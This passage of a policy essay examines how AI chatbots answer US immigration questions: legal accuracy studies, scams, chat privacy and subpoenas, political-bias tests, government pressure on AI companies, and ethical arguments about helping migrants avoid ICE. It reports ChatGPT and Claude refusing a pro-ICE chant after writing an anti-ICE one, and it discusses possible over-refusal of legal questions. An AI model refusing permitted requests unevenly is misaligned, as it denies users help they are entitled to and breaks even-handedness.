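Training a small model on official documents also doesn't easily make it reliable. *ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) describes how an independent researcher turned about 10,000 documents, mostly from the government, into 17,058 questions and answers, and trained a small Llama model on most of them for $29. On a test of 101 questions, the trained model was fully correct 16.8% of the time, compared with 4% for a somewhat larger Llama model without this training and 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

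The trained model did best on concrete questions about forms. It did worse than the untrained model on removal and asylum, although with eight questions on each topic, the difference could be chance. When asked what an officer should do after finding that an applicant has proved extreme hardship, it wrongly answered that the officer should approve the application. The officer can still refuse, so a family that believed the model might think approval was certain.

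The models saw no documents during the test, so the paper isn't a fair test of a tool that looks up the law as it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the questions and reference answers, took the test and graded it, which contradicts Shportun's statement that no model under evaluation had produced the reference answers. Claude's lead may partly reflect its role in writing and grading the test. A legal aid group choosing a tool should instead test it on its own clients' questions and have an immigration lawyer mark the answers.

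#### Immigration scams

The worst alternative is someone who pretends to be a lawyer. *Immigration Scams Surged as Trump’s Sweeps Lured Desperate People to Eager Defrauders* (Roy, D'Annunzio and McSwane, 2026) describes the case of Jasmir Urbina, a Nicaraguan asylum seeker who lived in New Orleans and had been attending her check-ins. As her November 2025 court date approached, she searched for help in Spanish and found a Facebook post that seemed to come from Catholic Charities, a well-known aid organization. The post led her to a WhatsApp conversation with "Susan Millan", who claimed to have a law degree. Urbina paid nearly $10,000 and had a five-minute video hearing with a man in a green uniform.

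Roy and McSwane (2026) report in *DHS Plans “All-Out War” on Immigration Scammers as Fraud Complaints Double* that scammers using a fake firm and a fake hearing caused a woman to miss her real court date, and the government deported her.

The Federal Trade Commission received about 960 complaints of immigration scams a year from 2021 until the 2024 election, and nearly 2,000 in 2025. Some of the increase could be due to greater awareness. Over five years, people reported losing at least $94.4 million in more than 6,200 complaints. But many victims never complain, and those without papers have a particular reason not to contact the government.

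These scammers often offer a way to avoid an in-person court hearing, so they target the same people who ask a chatbot whether to skip one. An assistant should warn these users that a hearing arranged over WhatsApp by someone they met on social media is almost certainly fake. Users can check their real court date on the immigration courts' website, look up a lawyer with the state bar, and call a charity on the number listed on its own site. The assistant can explain all of this without knowing their immigration status.

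Victims should be careful about where they report a scam, because Homeland Security Investigations, which is investigating these networks, is part of ICE. A victim without papers may want to ask a lawyer or legal aid group to make the report.

Relying on a chatbot alone would be a mistake for someone who can see a good lawyer this week. But for someone who would otherwise message "Susan Millan", even an incomplete chatbot answer could be far better, especially if it included that warning. Vals AI's verdict is right about replacing lawyers, but it would be a poor reason for chatbots to refuse these questions.

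### What people expose by asking

How long chats are kept depends on the company and the user's settings. In August 2025 Anthropic started asking users of its consumer apps whether it could train models on their chats. It said it would keep new chats for up to five years if they agreed, and for 30 days if they refused. Google has told Gemini users that it can keep a chat for up to three years once human reviewers have read it, even if the user deletes it. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days unless it had a legal reason to keep them.

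Courts can order an AI company to keep or hand over users' conversations because of a dispute that has nothing to do with those users. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the company had to do so until late September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

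Memory features can also expose what a user has told an assistant. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025. If a woman once asked about her expired visa, that fact could shape an answer months later, perhaps while a coworker is looking at her screen. An abusive husband who picks up her phone could read the original conversation. If she starts to describe her status, the assistant should tell her that she can turn memory off or use a temporary chat.

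Users can also publish a chat by accident. In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had shared them with a setting that let search engines find them. OpenAI removed the setting.

#### No lawyer, no privilege

Attorney-client privilege usually prevents the government from making a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to work through his defense, and agents found the resulting documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that privilege didn't protect them, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose data to the government. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, and Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if his lawyers had told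 him to use it. A legal aid group whose lawyers supervise its chatbot might therefore have a stronger claim to privilege, but it couldn't assure clients that their chats would be protected.

People who represent themselves may have a little more protection. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman hand over material about her use of ChatGPT in her lawsuit, because the law protects work that people do to prepare for litigation. Neither case involved immigration, and an immigrant preparing for a hearing can't be sure that a judge would follow *Warner*.

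#### Subpoenas and warrants for chats

The government can ask a chatbot company for a user's account records and conversations. Account records include the user's name, payment details and internet addresses, which can lead investigators to a home. Officials can often get these records with a subpoena. They generally need a search warrant from a judge to get conversations, and OpenAI's published policy has been to insist on one. But Congress wrote the main law on these requests in 1986, with email and data storage in mind, and how it applies to chatbots isn't settled.

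A search warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, so ICE should find it hard to get one for the chats of someone who has only overstayed a visa. It would be easier to get one for the chats of someone who came back after being deported, because that is a crime.

Immigration officers can issue administrative subpoenas without going to a judge, but if a company refuses to comply, they have to ask a court to enforce them. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that DHS had sent hundreds of these subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and other companies to identify the people behind accounts that criticized ICE or reported where its agents were. The companies complied with some of them.

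Government agencies have also gained access to chatbot records. In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security Investigations had obtained it in a child abuse case after a suspect told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had written. The same month, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles cited a man's use of ChatGPT as evidence that he had started a deadly wildfire.

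Both were criminal cases, and it is unclear whether ICE has ever used someone's chatbot records to find or deport them. The public might not know if it had, because most deportation files aren't public and a company can't always tell a user about a request. OpenAI reported 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts, according to Forbes, which is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Those figures predate the enforcement campaign and don't show how many requests concerned immigration.

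For most people, the risk that ICE will look for their chats is probably small. The agency has easier ways to locate people, such as jail records and its own check-in lists. The risk is greater for someone ICE is already investigating, because several immigration crimes require proof that the person acted willfully. If ChatGPT told a man that he had to register and he never did, the saved chat could be part of that proof.

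Officers who search a user's phone can read the same chats without asking the company for them. Police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, but border officers claim much broader powers. Someone with a sensitive chat history would benefit from knowing this before flying abroad.

### What an assistant should ask about status

An assistant usually doesn't need to ask whether someone is undocumented, because it can explain which facts would change the answer and let the user work out which ones apply.

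| Fact | Why it matters | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has a removal order | It affects their right to stay, the risk at a check-in and what ICE may do at the door. | Explain both situations, and how to check the case on the immigration courts' website. |
| How they entered the country | It can decide whether they are eligible for bond. | Describe the rules for people who came on a visa and for people who crossed without inspection. |
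| When they arrived | Asylum has a one-year deadline. | State the deadline and say that there are exceptions. |
| Whether they have been deported before | Being in the country may be a felony. | Tell everyone that a past deportation is a reason to see a lawyer before contacting the government. |
| Name, address and immigration file number | They don't change a general answer. | Don't ask. Leave blanks in any draft for the user to fill in offline. |

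Immigration Bench provides the best evidence against having chatbots ask many questions. Models that asked the simulated person more questions earned credit for finding facts, but their legal guidance was no better and they didn't score higher overall. That may change as models get better at applying the law, so developers should keep checking whether more questions help. For now, a chatbot that asks about someone's deportation history may expose them without improving the answer.

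Some users who judge their own immigration status will get it wrong. For example, a woman who was in the back seat of a car when a border officer waved it through may believe that she entered illegally, though the law may treat her as having been admitted. If so, she might be able to apply for a green card through her husband, which she thinks she can't do. A chatbot can mention this possibility, but she needs a lawyer to go through the details of her entry with her under attorney-client privilege.

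When an assistant needs a fact, it should ask about the paper or the appointment rather than the person. It can tell a hearing from a check-in by asking whether the notice came from a court or from ICE, and it can start advising a woman with agents at her door by asking whether the paper has a judge's signature. Her answer may reveal something about her status, but much less than if the assistant asked whether she was in the country legally.

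Pham and Garcia want apps to sound warm so that people feel comfortable sharing painful experiences. They cite a study in which a panel rated ChatGPT's replies to patients as more empathetic than doctors' replies in 72.85% of cases. Users' comfort matters in a legal aid app that collects an asylum story for a lawyer. But in an ordinary chatbot, the same warmth could lead a frightened person to give details that nobody needs and that no legal privilege protects.

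An assistant should say early on that users should leave out names and file numbers, and that a lawyer can offer confidentiality a chatbot can't. One sentence is enough for this warning, and it can wait until officers have gone if they are already at the door.

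## Political neutrality and government pressure on AI companies

An assistant that tells a woman she may keep her door shut to ICE agents can look partisan to someone who wants them to arrest her husband. Whether it is partisan depends on what "neutral" means. An assistant could be neutral by taking no side on immigration policy questions, such as whether ICE should deport people who have lived in the country for twenty years. It could also give equal help to users who disagree, writing as good a speech for a supporter of ICE as for an opponent. Or it could describe the law accurately to anyone who asks.

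Helping both political sides equally can conflict with being honest. Suppose one student asks an AI assistant for an essay arguing that the Fourth Amendment protects undocumented people, and another asks for an essay arguing that it doesn't. Equal help would mean two equally persuasive essays. But several federal appeals courts have applied the amendment to noncitizens, so an honest version of the second essay would have to argue that those courts were wrong, and it would probably persuade fewer readers.

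An accurate description of the law can also sound partisan. If a woman asks whether ICE can hold her brother without bond, she needs to know that most federal appeals courts that have considered the no-bond policy have rejected it, but that the Fifth Circuit has upheld it. A supporter of the policy might hear the first part as criticism of the president. Omitting that part might make the answer sound more balanced, but it would give her a worse idea of her brother's chances.

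A rule that applies to everyone can still restrict one side more than the other. A ban on tracking people without their consent affects ICE more than immigrants, because ICE's job requires finding people and most immigrants have no need to track anyone.

Someone who asks about a warrant or a court date most needs accurate legal information. An assistant that gives such information to everyone would also have to answer a man who asks how to report his neighbor to ICE, since reporting someone is lawful. It could warn him that knowingly lying to federal officers is a crime. If it explained the first person's rights but wouldn't tell him that ICE has a tip line, he could fairly complain of bias.

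### Chants for and against ICE

During the June 2025 protests against ICE's immigration raids, Olinga tested five chatbots for the Gizmodo article *I Asked AI to Write a Protest Chant*. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all wrote a chant against the raids when he asked for one. When he asked them to make it "more subversive", only Gemini declined.

For *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant*, Olinga asked the same chatbots for a chant supporting ICE. Grok, Gemini and Meta AI wrote one, while ChatGPT and Claude declined. ChatGPT's stated reason was that chants for crackdowns on "vulnerable populations" can be harmful, and Claude's was similar. When Olinga pointed out that both had already written chants against ICE, their replies defended those chants as free speech and organizing.

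A chant for ICE is free speech too, but ChatGPT and Claude didn't give equal help with both chants. They justified their refusals with a view of the raids, so it's also hard to argue that they took no side. Claude's behavior fits badly with its training. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained its models to avoid producing rhetoric that could serve as propaganda, among other traits. A model that followed that trait strictly would have declined both chants.

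But the two prompts differed in more than their position on ICE. Olinga asked for a "protest chant" against the agency and an "anti-protest chant" for it, and Claude's refusal mentioned opposing protests as well as supporting raids. Claude might have answered a plain request for a pro-ICE slogan differently. Olinga also described only one attempt at each prompt, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently the next time. ChatGPT remembered from earlier sessions that he was a journalist, so it might have given a new user a different reply.

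The chants show even less about how chatbots handle requests for legal help. A slogan is persuasion, and a chatbot could refuse to write one for anybody while still explaining what a judge's warrant looks like. When ChatGPT and Claude declined the pro-ICE chant, they offered to discuss enforcement policy and the law instead. Olinga asked one legal question, whether he could be arrested for requesting the anti-ICE chant, and the four chatbots that answered all said no. That question was easy, so the answers are little guide to what the chatbots would tell someone with a removal order.

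### How the companies measure political bias

AI companies have run much larger tests on their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, or if it wrote a chant for only one side.

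Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. The comparison may slightly favor Claude, because Anthropic tested it with its usual system prompt (instructions given before a conversation), which asks for even-handedness. GPT-5 had no system prompt, but neither did Gemini, which scored highest.

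Anthropic used a Claude model as the judge, which is an obvious weakness, so it had other models grade some of the replies as a check. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders had agreed in a similar exercise (85%). The biggest gap was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader could easily make the same mistake with questions about ICE. If a woman asks whether she has to open her door, a polite summary of the debate over immigration enforcement would be neutral but wouldn't answer her question.

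OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one describes the country as being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border. GPT-5 graded the replies for several kinds of bias, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and refusals with no good reason.

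OpenAI scored its models for political bias on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did, which gives conservatives some reason for their suspicions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any political bias, partly because most people aren't asking about politics.

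Neither company gives a separate score for immigration, and both graded models they have since replaced. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, which a chatbot would need for questions about this week's raids. Quartz, which is outside both companies, tested chatbots on the politics of immigration, but its test is even older.

The scores mainly measure the first two kinds of neutrality, taking no side and giving equal help. A model could score well and still misstate the law on warrants to everyone. Vals AI's immigration test is more relevant to legal accuracy, but it doesn't check whether supporters and opponents of ICE get equally good answers.

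Neither kind of test solves the smaller problem of wording. Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones. Many supporters of enforcement consider "undocumented" a euphemism, and many opponents consider "illegal alien" an insult. In a legal answer, the assistant can often avoid both terms by stating the relevant fact, such as "someone with a removal order" or "someone who overstayed a visa", which is usually also more accurate.

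### The executive order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor ideological dogmas. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives examples about race and gender, such as a model that changed the race of historical figures in pictures, but doesn't mention immigration.

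The order doesn't apply to what a chatbot tells an ordinary customer. Trump wrote in it that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), likewise excludes rules about uses of AI outside government. If an undocumented man asks ChatGPT about his hearing, the order doesn't require OpenAI to answer in any particular way.

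The guidance requires new federal contracts for language models to include the two principles, and it gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply at least their usage policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of answers that safety filters block, and the results of bias tests. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

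The order could still affect consumers indirectly. Training one model for everyone is cheaper than training a separate one for the government, so a company might change its main model to please federal buyers. But a vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its system prompt or model specification, which costs much less than retraining.

Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November post on political bias to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The order Trump signed in July as part of that campaign may well have affected when Anthropic published the post and how it presented the results. But the order can't have been the original reason for the work, because Anthropic had been reporting political bias tests since February 2025.

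The order would apply to a model that an immigration agency bought to answer the public's questions. Under the order's truthfulness principle, a model must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". If someone asked the agency's chatbot whether officers can enter a home with a warrant of removal, it should therefore explain that ICE's claim that they can is disputed. The order gives officials no basis for requiring the chatbot to give only ICE's position.

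### Anthropic's limits on surveillance

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, September 2025) cites two anonymous senior officials who said that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement, and that it wouldn't make an exception to its usage policy for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could use Claude, because all three carry out surveillance.

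The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, based on politics, and that it could interpret the rules' vague terms broadly. They had a point about the vagueness, since the policy didn't define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seems to allow monitoring that the law permits.

The charge of political bias is weaker. Albergotti noted that Anthropic's position had long been in effect. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a clause that prohibited tracking a person's location or communications without consent, whichever party was in power. A month before the dispute became public, Anthropic reworded its law enforcement rules and said this did not change what they allowed. Agencies could still use Claude for back-office work and some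 kinds of analysis, so the rules didn't exclude ICE entirely.

Albergotti didn't describe a specific request from ICE, so his report doesn't establish that the agency wanted Claude to find immigrants. Still, a supporter of ICE could reasonably ask why Claude may help a woman keep officers out of her home but not help them track her husband. Anthropic could answer that the rule against tracking also protects officers, because an activist may not use Claude to follow one home. The rule is neutral in that sense, though it hinders ICE more than it hinders the activist.

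#### The Pentagon dispute in 2026

A larger fight, over military rather than immigration work, began early in 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

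In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This allowed it to stop contractors from using Claude in their government work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation at issue there "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", as quoted in EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. It did not dispute the California judge's conclusions, but held that the government didn't need to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The majority said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according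 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed this request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

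The Pentagon dispute shows how much pressure the government will put on an AI company over what its model refuses to do. But the government wanted Claude to do more for it, and no one in the case asked for Claude to help immigrants less. The D.C. Circuit cited occasions when Claude had refused official requests as evidence against Anthropic.

Anthropic's stand may also protect undocumented people less than it seems to. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans, and EFF describes the exception as covering "U.S. persons". In surveillance law, that term generally includes citizens and green card holders but not people who have overstayed a visa. The broader ban on tracking in Anthropic's usage policy covers everyone, so it would protect undocumented people better, as long as the government has to follow it.

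In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted a new contract clause. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would let an agency use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and would bar the model from refusing because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected that limits in a vendor's standard terms would probably have no effect under the clause. If ICE bought Claude under such a clause, Anthropic could struggle to enforce its ban on tracking. The clause wouldn't change the terms for a family using the Claude app.

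Another government action in 2026 could have affected immigrants much more directly. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that on June 12 the government instructed Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals. Read literally, that would exclude every undocumented user, along with green card holders and many Anthropic employees. The instruction did not restrict what the models could tell people about immigration.

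### AI companies' work for ICE

ICE's best-known AI contractor is Palantir, a data analysis company that doesn't offer a consumer chatbot. Palantir has supplied the agency with case management software since 2014. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay it about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest and tracking who has left the country. ICE also has a Palantir tool that uses a language model to summarize and translate tips from the public, so an AI may process a tip before an officer sees it.

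Tech workers have objected for years to their companies' work with immigration authorities. In 2018 Microsoft workers asked their company to cancel its contract with ICE, and Amazon workers asked theirs to stop providing Palantir with computing services. Thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter in May 2025 criticizing its work for the Trump administration. After an ICE officer killed Renee Good in January 2026, hundreds of tech workers, including some at Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter urging their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE and press the White House to pull agents out of cities. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that ICE was "going too far".

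These objections concern what companies sell to the government. They don't show that employees want chatbots to help people hide, or that an executive's opinion of ICE affects what a model tells someone about a removal order.

Supplying a model to a government agency doesn't in itself give that agency access to other customers' chats. Someone who learns that a chatbot's developer works for the government might fear that ICE can read her questions, but ICE would still have to go through the usual legal process to get them.

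### Pressure to refuse immigrants' questions

Officials have pressured technology companies over immigration enforcement, most openly when Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock. They have also attacked know-your-rights teaching, and Tom Homan took his complaint about it to the Justice Department. Officials could easily make the same complaint about a chatbot that gives the same advice to far more people.

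Neither the executive order nor the budget office's guidance directs companies to make chatbots refuse immigrants' questions, and the Pentagon wasn't asking for that either. An official could have made such a demand in private, but without evidence of one, attributing a particular refusal to government pressure is conjecture. A chatbot that won't discuss a removal order may be reacting to the word "illegal" or following a general rule against giving legal advice.

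Companies may also have made their models more cautious without being asked, to protect federal contracts. The limited evidence points slightly the other way. In the test by Escher and colleagues, newer models gave more legal advice than older ones, and OpenAI's models gave more than average even though the company sells to the government. The test covered several fields of law, so it could miss a change limited to questions about ICE.

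A company that did receive such a demand would have some legal protection. The Eyes Up ruling went against officials who had pressured Apple and Facebook, and the California ruling for Anthropic suggests that the government can't punish an AI company for criticizing it. However, the California ruling protected Anthropic's own public statements, and it is less settled whether the First Amendment also protects Claude's answers. A company that depends on federal contracts might also give in before a court could decide.

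Outside researchers could look for this kind of change without access to a company's records. They could ask each major chatbot the same questions about warrants and court dates every month, save the full replies, and compare them before and after a public dispute or a new contract. They should also ask comparable questions about tenants' rights or traffic stops. If only the immigration answers became vaguer, that wouldn't prove an official had intervened, but researchers could ask the company to explain that specific change.

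## Arguments for and against an assistant helping

A developer has to decide what its assistant should do for people who want to avoid ICE, even if no official is pressuring it. Philosophers have long argued over whether migrants must obey immigration law and whether anyone may help them break it. Their arguments are about migrants, citizens and smugglers, so a developer who uses them has to check whether each one also holds for a chatbot.

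Three invented people make the disagreements easier to see:

- A mother of two US citizens has lived in the country for fifteen years and has no criminal record. She has heard about arrests at ICE check-ins and asks whether to skip hers next week.
- A man has a final removal order and a conviction for a violent assault. He asks where he can stay so that ICE won't find him.
- An asylum seeker lost before an immigration judge and has appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals. She asks whether she can move in with her sister so that ICE won't arrest her while she waits.

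### Upholding valid removal orders

On one view, an assistant should never help anyone defeat a valid removal order. Defeating an order here means making it useless by hiding or lying, not getting it reversed on appeal. The argument has four premises:

1. A democratic state may decide who enters and who stays.
2. If it applies reasonably just rules through fair procedures, the people those rules cover should comply.
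3. Someone who hides from a removal order takes an unfair advantage over people who obeyed theirs or waited abroad for a visa.
4. An assistant shouldn't help people commit wrongs of this kind.

The political philosopher David Miller defends the first premise in *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*. He thinks that people value living under decisions they can recognize as their own, and that this requires some continuity in the group that decides. Immigration changes what a country has to spend on housing and schools, and immigrants who become citizens can vote to reverse earlier decisions. Miller defends only the right of citizens to choose an immigration policy, not any particular policy. He also thinks a country doesn't have to give the people it turns away a vote on that policy, since universities reject applicants without letting them vote on admissions.

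Miller has also argued that migrants are morally bound to obey just immigration law because they have a "natural duty" to comply with just institutions. Christofidis rejects this in *Why Prospective Migrants aren't Morally Obliged to Comply with Immigration Law*, arguing that a law can be addressed to someone without applying to them in the way that creates a duty. But her thesis covers only people still outside the country. Miller notes that those already inside are partly under the state's jurisdiction, and Christofidis leaves open what duties they have.

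She thinks that people who enter through official channels tacitly consent to the rules on entry. If that reasoning also applied to the rules on staying, someone who overstayed a visa would have a stronger duty to leave than someone who crossed the border without authorization.

The third premise is that these migrants jumped the queue. Current Affairs (2017) describes how the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah used it to argue that people should report immigration fraud, and disputes his conclusion. The Nation's *Should Immigration Laws Be Respected?* gives the usual reply, that most of these migrants had no queue they could ever join. This is a good answer to the charge that they should have waited their turn, but it is less convincing as an answer to a woman who has spent ten years abroad waiting for a family visa, because she did have a queue and stayed in it.

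There is also unfairness among people already in the country. Since ICE began making arrests at check-ins, people who keep their appointments have been easier to catch than those who disappear. An assistant that helped people disappear would make this worse, although ICE is responsible for making check-ins a place of arrest.

#### The objection from settled lives

The most serious objection is that deporting someone is different from refusing to let them in. Javier Hidalgo, a philosopher who defends resistance to immigration law, imagines Leticia, a poor citizen of both the US and Mexico who costs US taxpayers more than she pays in and whose values differ from most Americans'. He asks why self-determination would allow the US to keep out her twin sister in Mexico but not to expel Leticia.

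Miller answers that Leticia has a right to remain. Part of that right comes from citizenship, but part belongs to every permanent resident, because people need to be able to settle somewhere, form relationships and pursue plans that depend on the place. The mother who has lived in the country for fifteen years has all these interests. Miller presumably means lawful residents, but he doesn't mention legal status in his reasons for the right.

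He does warn that a strong interest doesn't always create a right. A keen ecologist may care more about a wood than its owner does, but still can't walk in and thin the trees. This comparison doesn't quite fit the mother, because she already lives in the country and isn't asking for access to somewhere new.

A better reply is that Congress should decide when long residence earns a right to stay. The political theorist Joseph Carens argues for an amnesty while accepting, for the sake of argument, that states may deport people who settle without permission, as a response in Boston Review explains. Baubock agrees with Carens that time in the country is the right measure of a person's moral claim to stay, but adds that states have other duties that can conflict with that claim. Both are discussing what governments should do, so someone could accept Carens's argument and still think that a chatbot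 shouldn't decide for itself who gets an amnesty. The objection does show, though, that the duty to leave is much weaker for the mother than for someone who arrived last month.

### Helping with everything lawful and nothing criminal

Many people would find it simpler to let the law decide which requests an assistant helps with. Americans disagree deeply about immigration, and they settle the question for the time being through legislation. A technology company has no authority to make the rules stricter by withholding lawful help, or looser by helping people commit crimes. Everyone is entitled to know the law and use it, including people the government wants to deport.

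*The Rights of Irregular Migrants* (Carens 2008) gives some support for the part of this rule that favors helping. Carens argues that even if a state may exclude irregular migrants, they are entitled to their wages, safe workplaces and public education for their children. So that migrants can use these rights, he proposes a "firewall" between the officials who protect the rights and those who enforce immigration law. An assistant that followed the same idea would help an undocumented worker recover unpaid wages just as it would help a citizen, and wouldn't pass anything the worker said to ICE.

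*The Elusive Rights of an Invisible Population* (2008), a response to Carens, objects that his firewall has serious problems of coherence and feasibility, because the state must guarantee rights to people while denying them legal residence. Most of that difficulty doesn't apply to a chatbot, which isn't responsible for deporting them.

#### When the law doesn't give a clear answer

Much of what people ask about, such as overstaying a visa, is a civil violation, which is unlawful but not criminal. An assistant that treats civil violations like crimes has to refuse almost every request from someone who has overstayed, while treating them like lawful conduct may require it to help some people hide from final removal orders.

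Suppose two men with final removal orders are hiding in the same motel. One came on a tourist visa and the other crossed the border without inspection. Because the failure-to-depart law depends on the ground for the removal order, hiding may be a felony for the first man but not the second. It would be absurd for an assistant to help one find a room and refuse the other.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the assistant should instead distinguish between kinds of help. It would explain the law to both men but help neither hide, since both are violating at least civil law by staying. I think most developers would choose this approach, but it is no longer a rule against helping with crimes.

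The rule works better when officers exceed their powers, as long as "the law" means statutes and court rulings rather than an agency's claims. For example, the assistant would tell residents that they can still refuse consent despite ICE's memo on entering homes. It wouldn't help them fight the officers at the door, because using force could be a crime even if a court later ruled against ICE.

Under this rule, people have to put up with an unlawful act and go to court afterwards, perhaps from a detention center. Defenders of the rule would answer that if people fought officers whenever they judged an entry unlawful, they would sometimes be wrong, and more people would get hurt.

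### Resisting unjust immigration law

Hidalgo rejects the idea that migrants must wait for Congress or the courts. Hidalgo, in *Resistance to Unjust Immigration Restrictions*, points out that states enforce these restrictions with detention, tasers and sometimes live ammunition. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person facing an unjust threat of harm may take nonviolent action to avert it.
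2. Other people may take nonviolent action to protect her.
3. When an immigration restriction is unjust, enforcing it is an unjust threat of harm.
4. So migrants may evade unjust restrictions, and others may help them.

Hidalgo argues in *Unjust Borders* that migrants may deceive immigration agents and even use defensive force against them, and that smugglers may help people cross borders.

In *Justifying Resistance to Immigration Law*, Yong (2018) considers only "mere noncompliance", meaning breaking immigration law without violence, and argues that injustice alone doesn't justify it. In his view, people have a duty to obey a law that has legitimate authority, usually even when the law is somewhat unjust.

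Yong bases that authority on a legitimate state's right to run its own affairs without outside interference, because the usual explanations, such as having a vote, don't work for migrants. A state can't manage its labor market or public services without some control over immigration, and it would lose that control if large numbers of people ignored its rules. Migrants therefore share a duty to prevent that, and each does their part by complying.

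The duty does not hold when a law is so unjust that it violates human rights. Yong's main examples are laws that shut out refugees and laws that unduly keep citizens apart from close family. His argument applies only to genuine constitutional democracies, which protect the basic rights of all their citizens equally.

Hidalgo had anticipated this kind of argument, replying that a state can't demand noninterference while it threatens outsiders with unjust harm. Yong answers that an unfair tariff wrongs foreign exporters but doesn't entitle them to smuggle their goods in. The comparison is less convincing for deportation, which can force a person out of their home, a more serious harm than the money an exporter loses to a tariff. But Yong can treat the worst of these cases as human rights violations, and his view explains better than Hidalgo's why an ordinary unfair rule might still deserve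 obedience.

#### Whether the permission extends to a chatbot

Even if the mother is morally permitted to skip her check-in, it doesn't follow that a company's product is permitted to help her. *The Ethics of Resisting Immigration Law*, a survey of this debate, covers unauthorized migrants, smugglers, and citizens who defy laws against helping or dealing with migrants. A chatbot differs from all of these because it answers millions of strangers.

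Hidalgo's second premise seems to cover helpers of every kind, including engineers. But a helper needs to know that the threat is unjust in this case. A pastor who has known a family for ten years may have good grounds to believe that, while a chatbot has only a few sentences from someone it can't identify.

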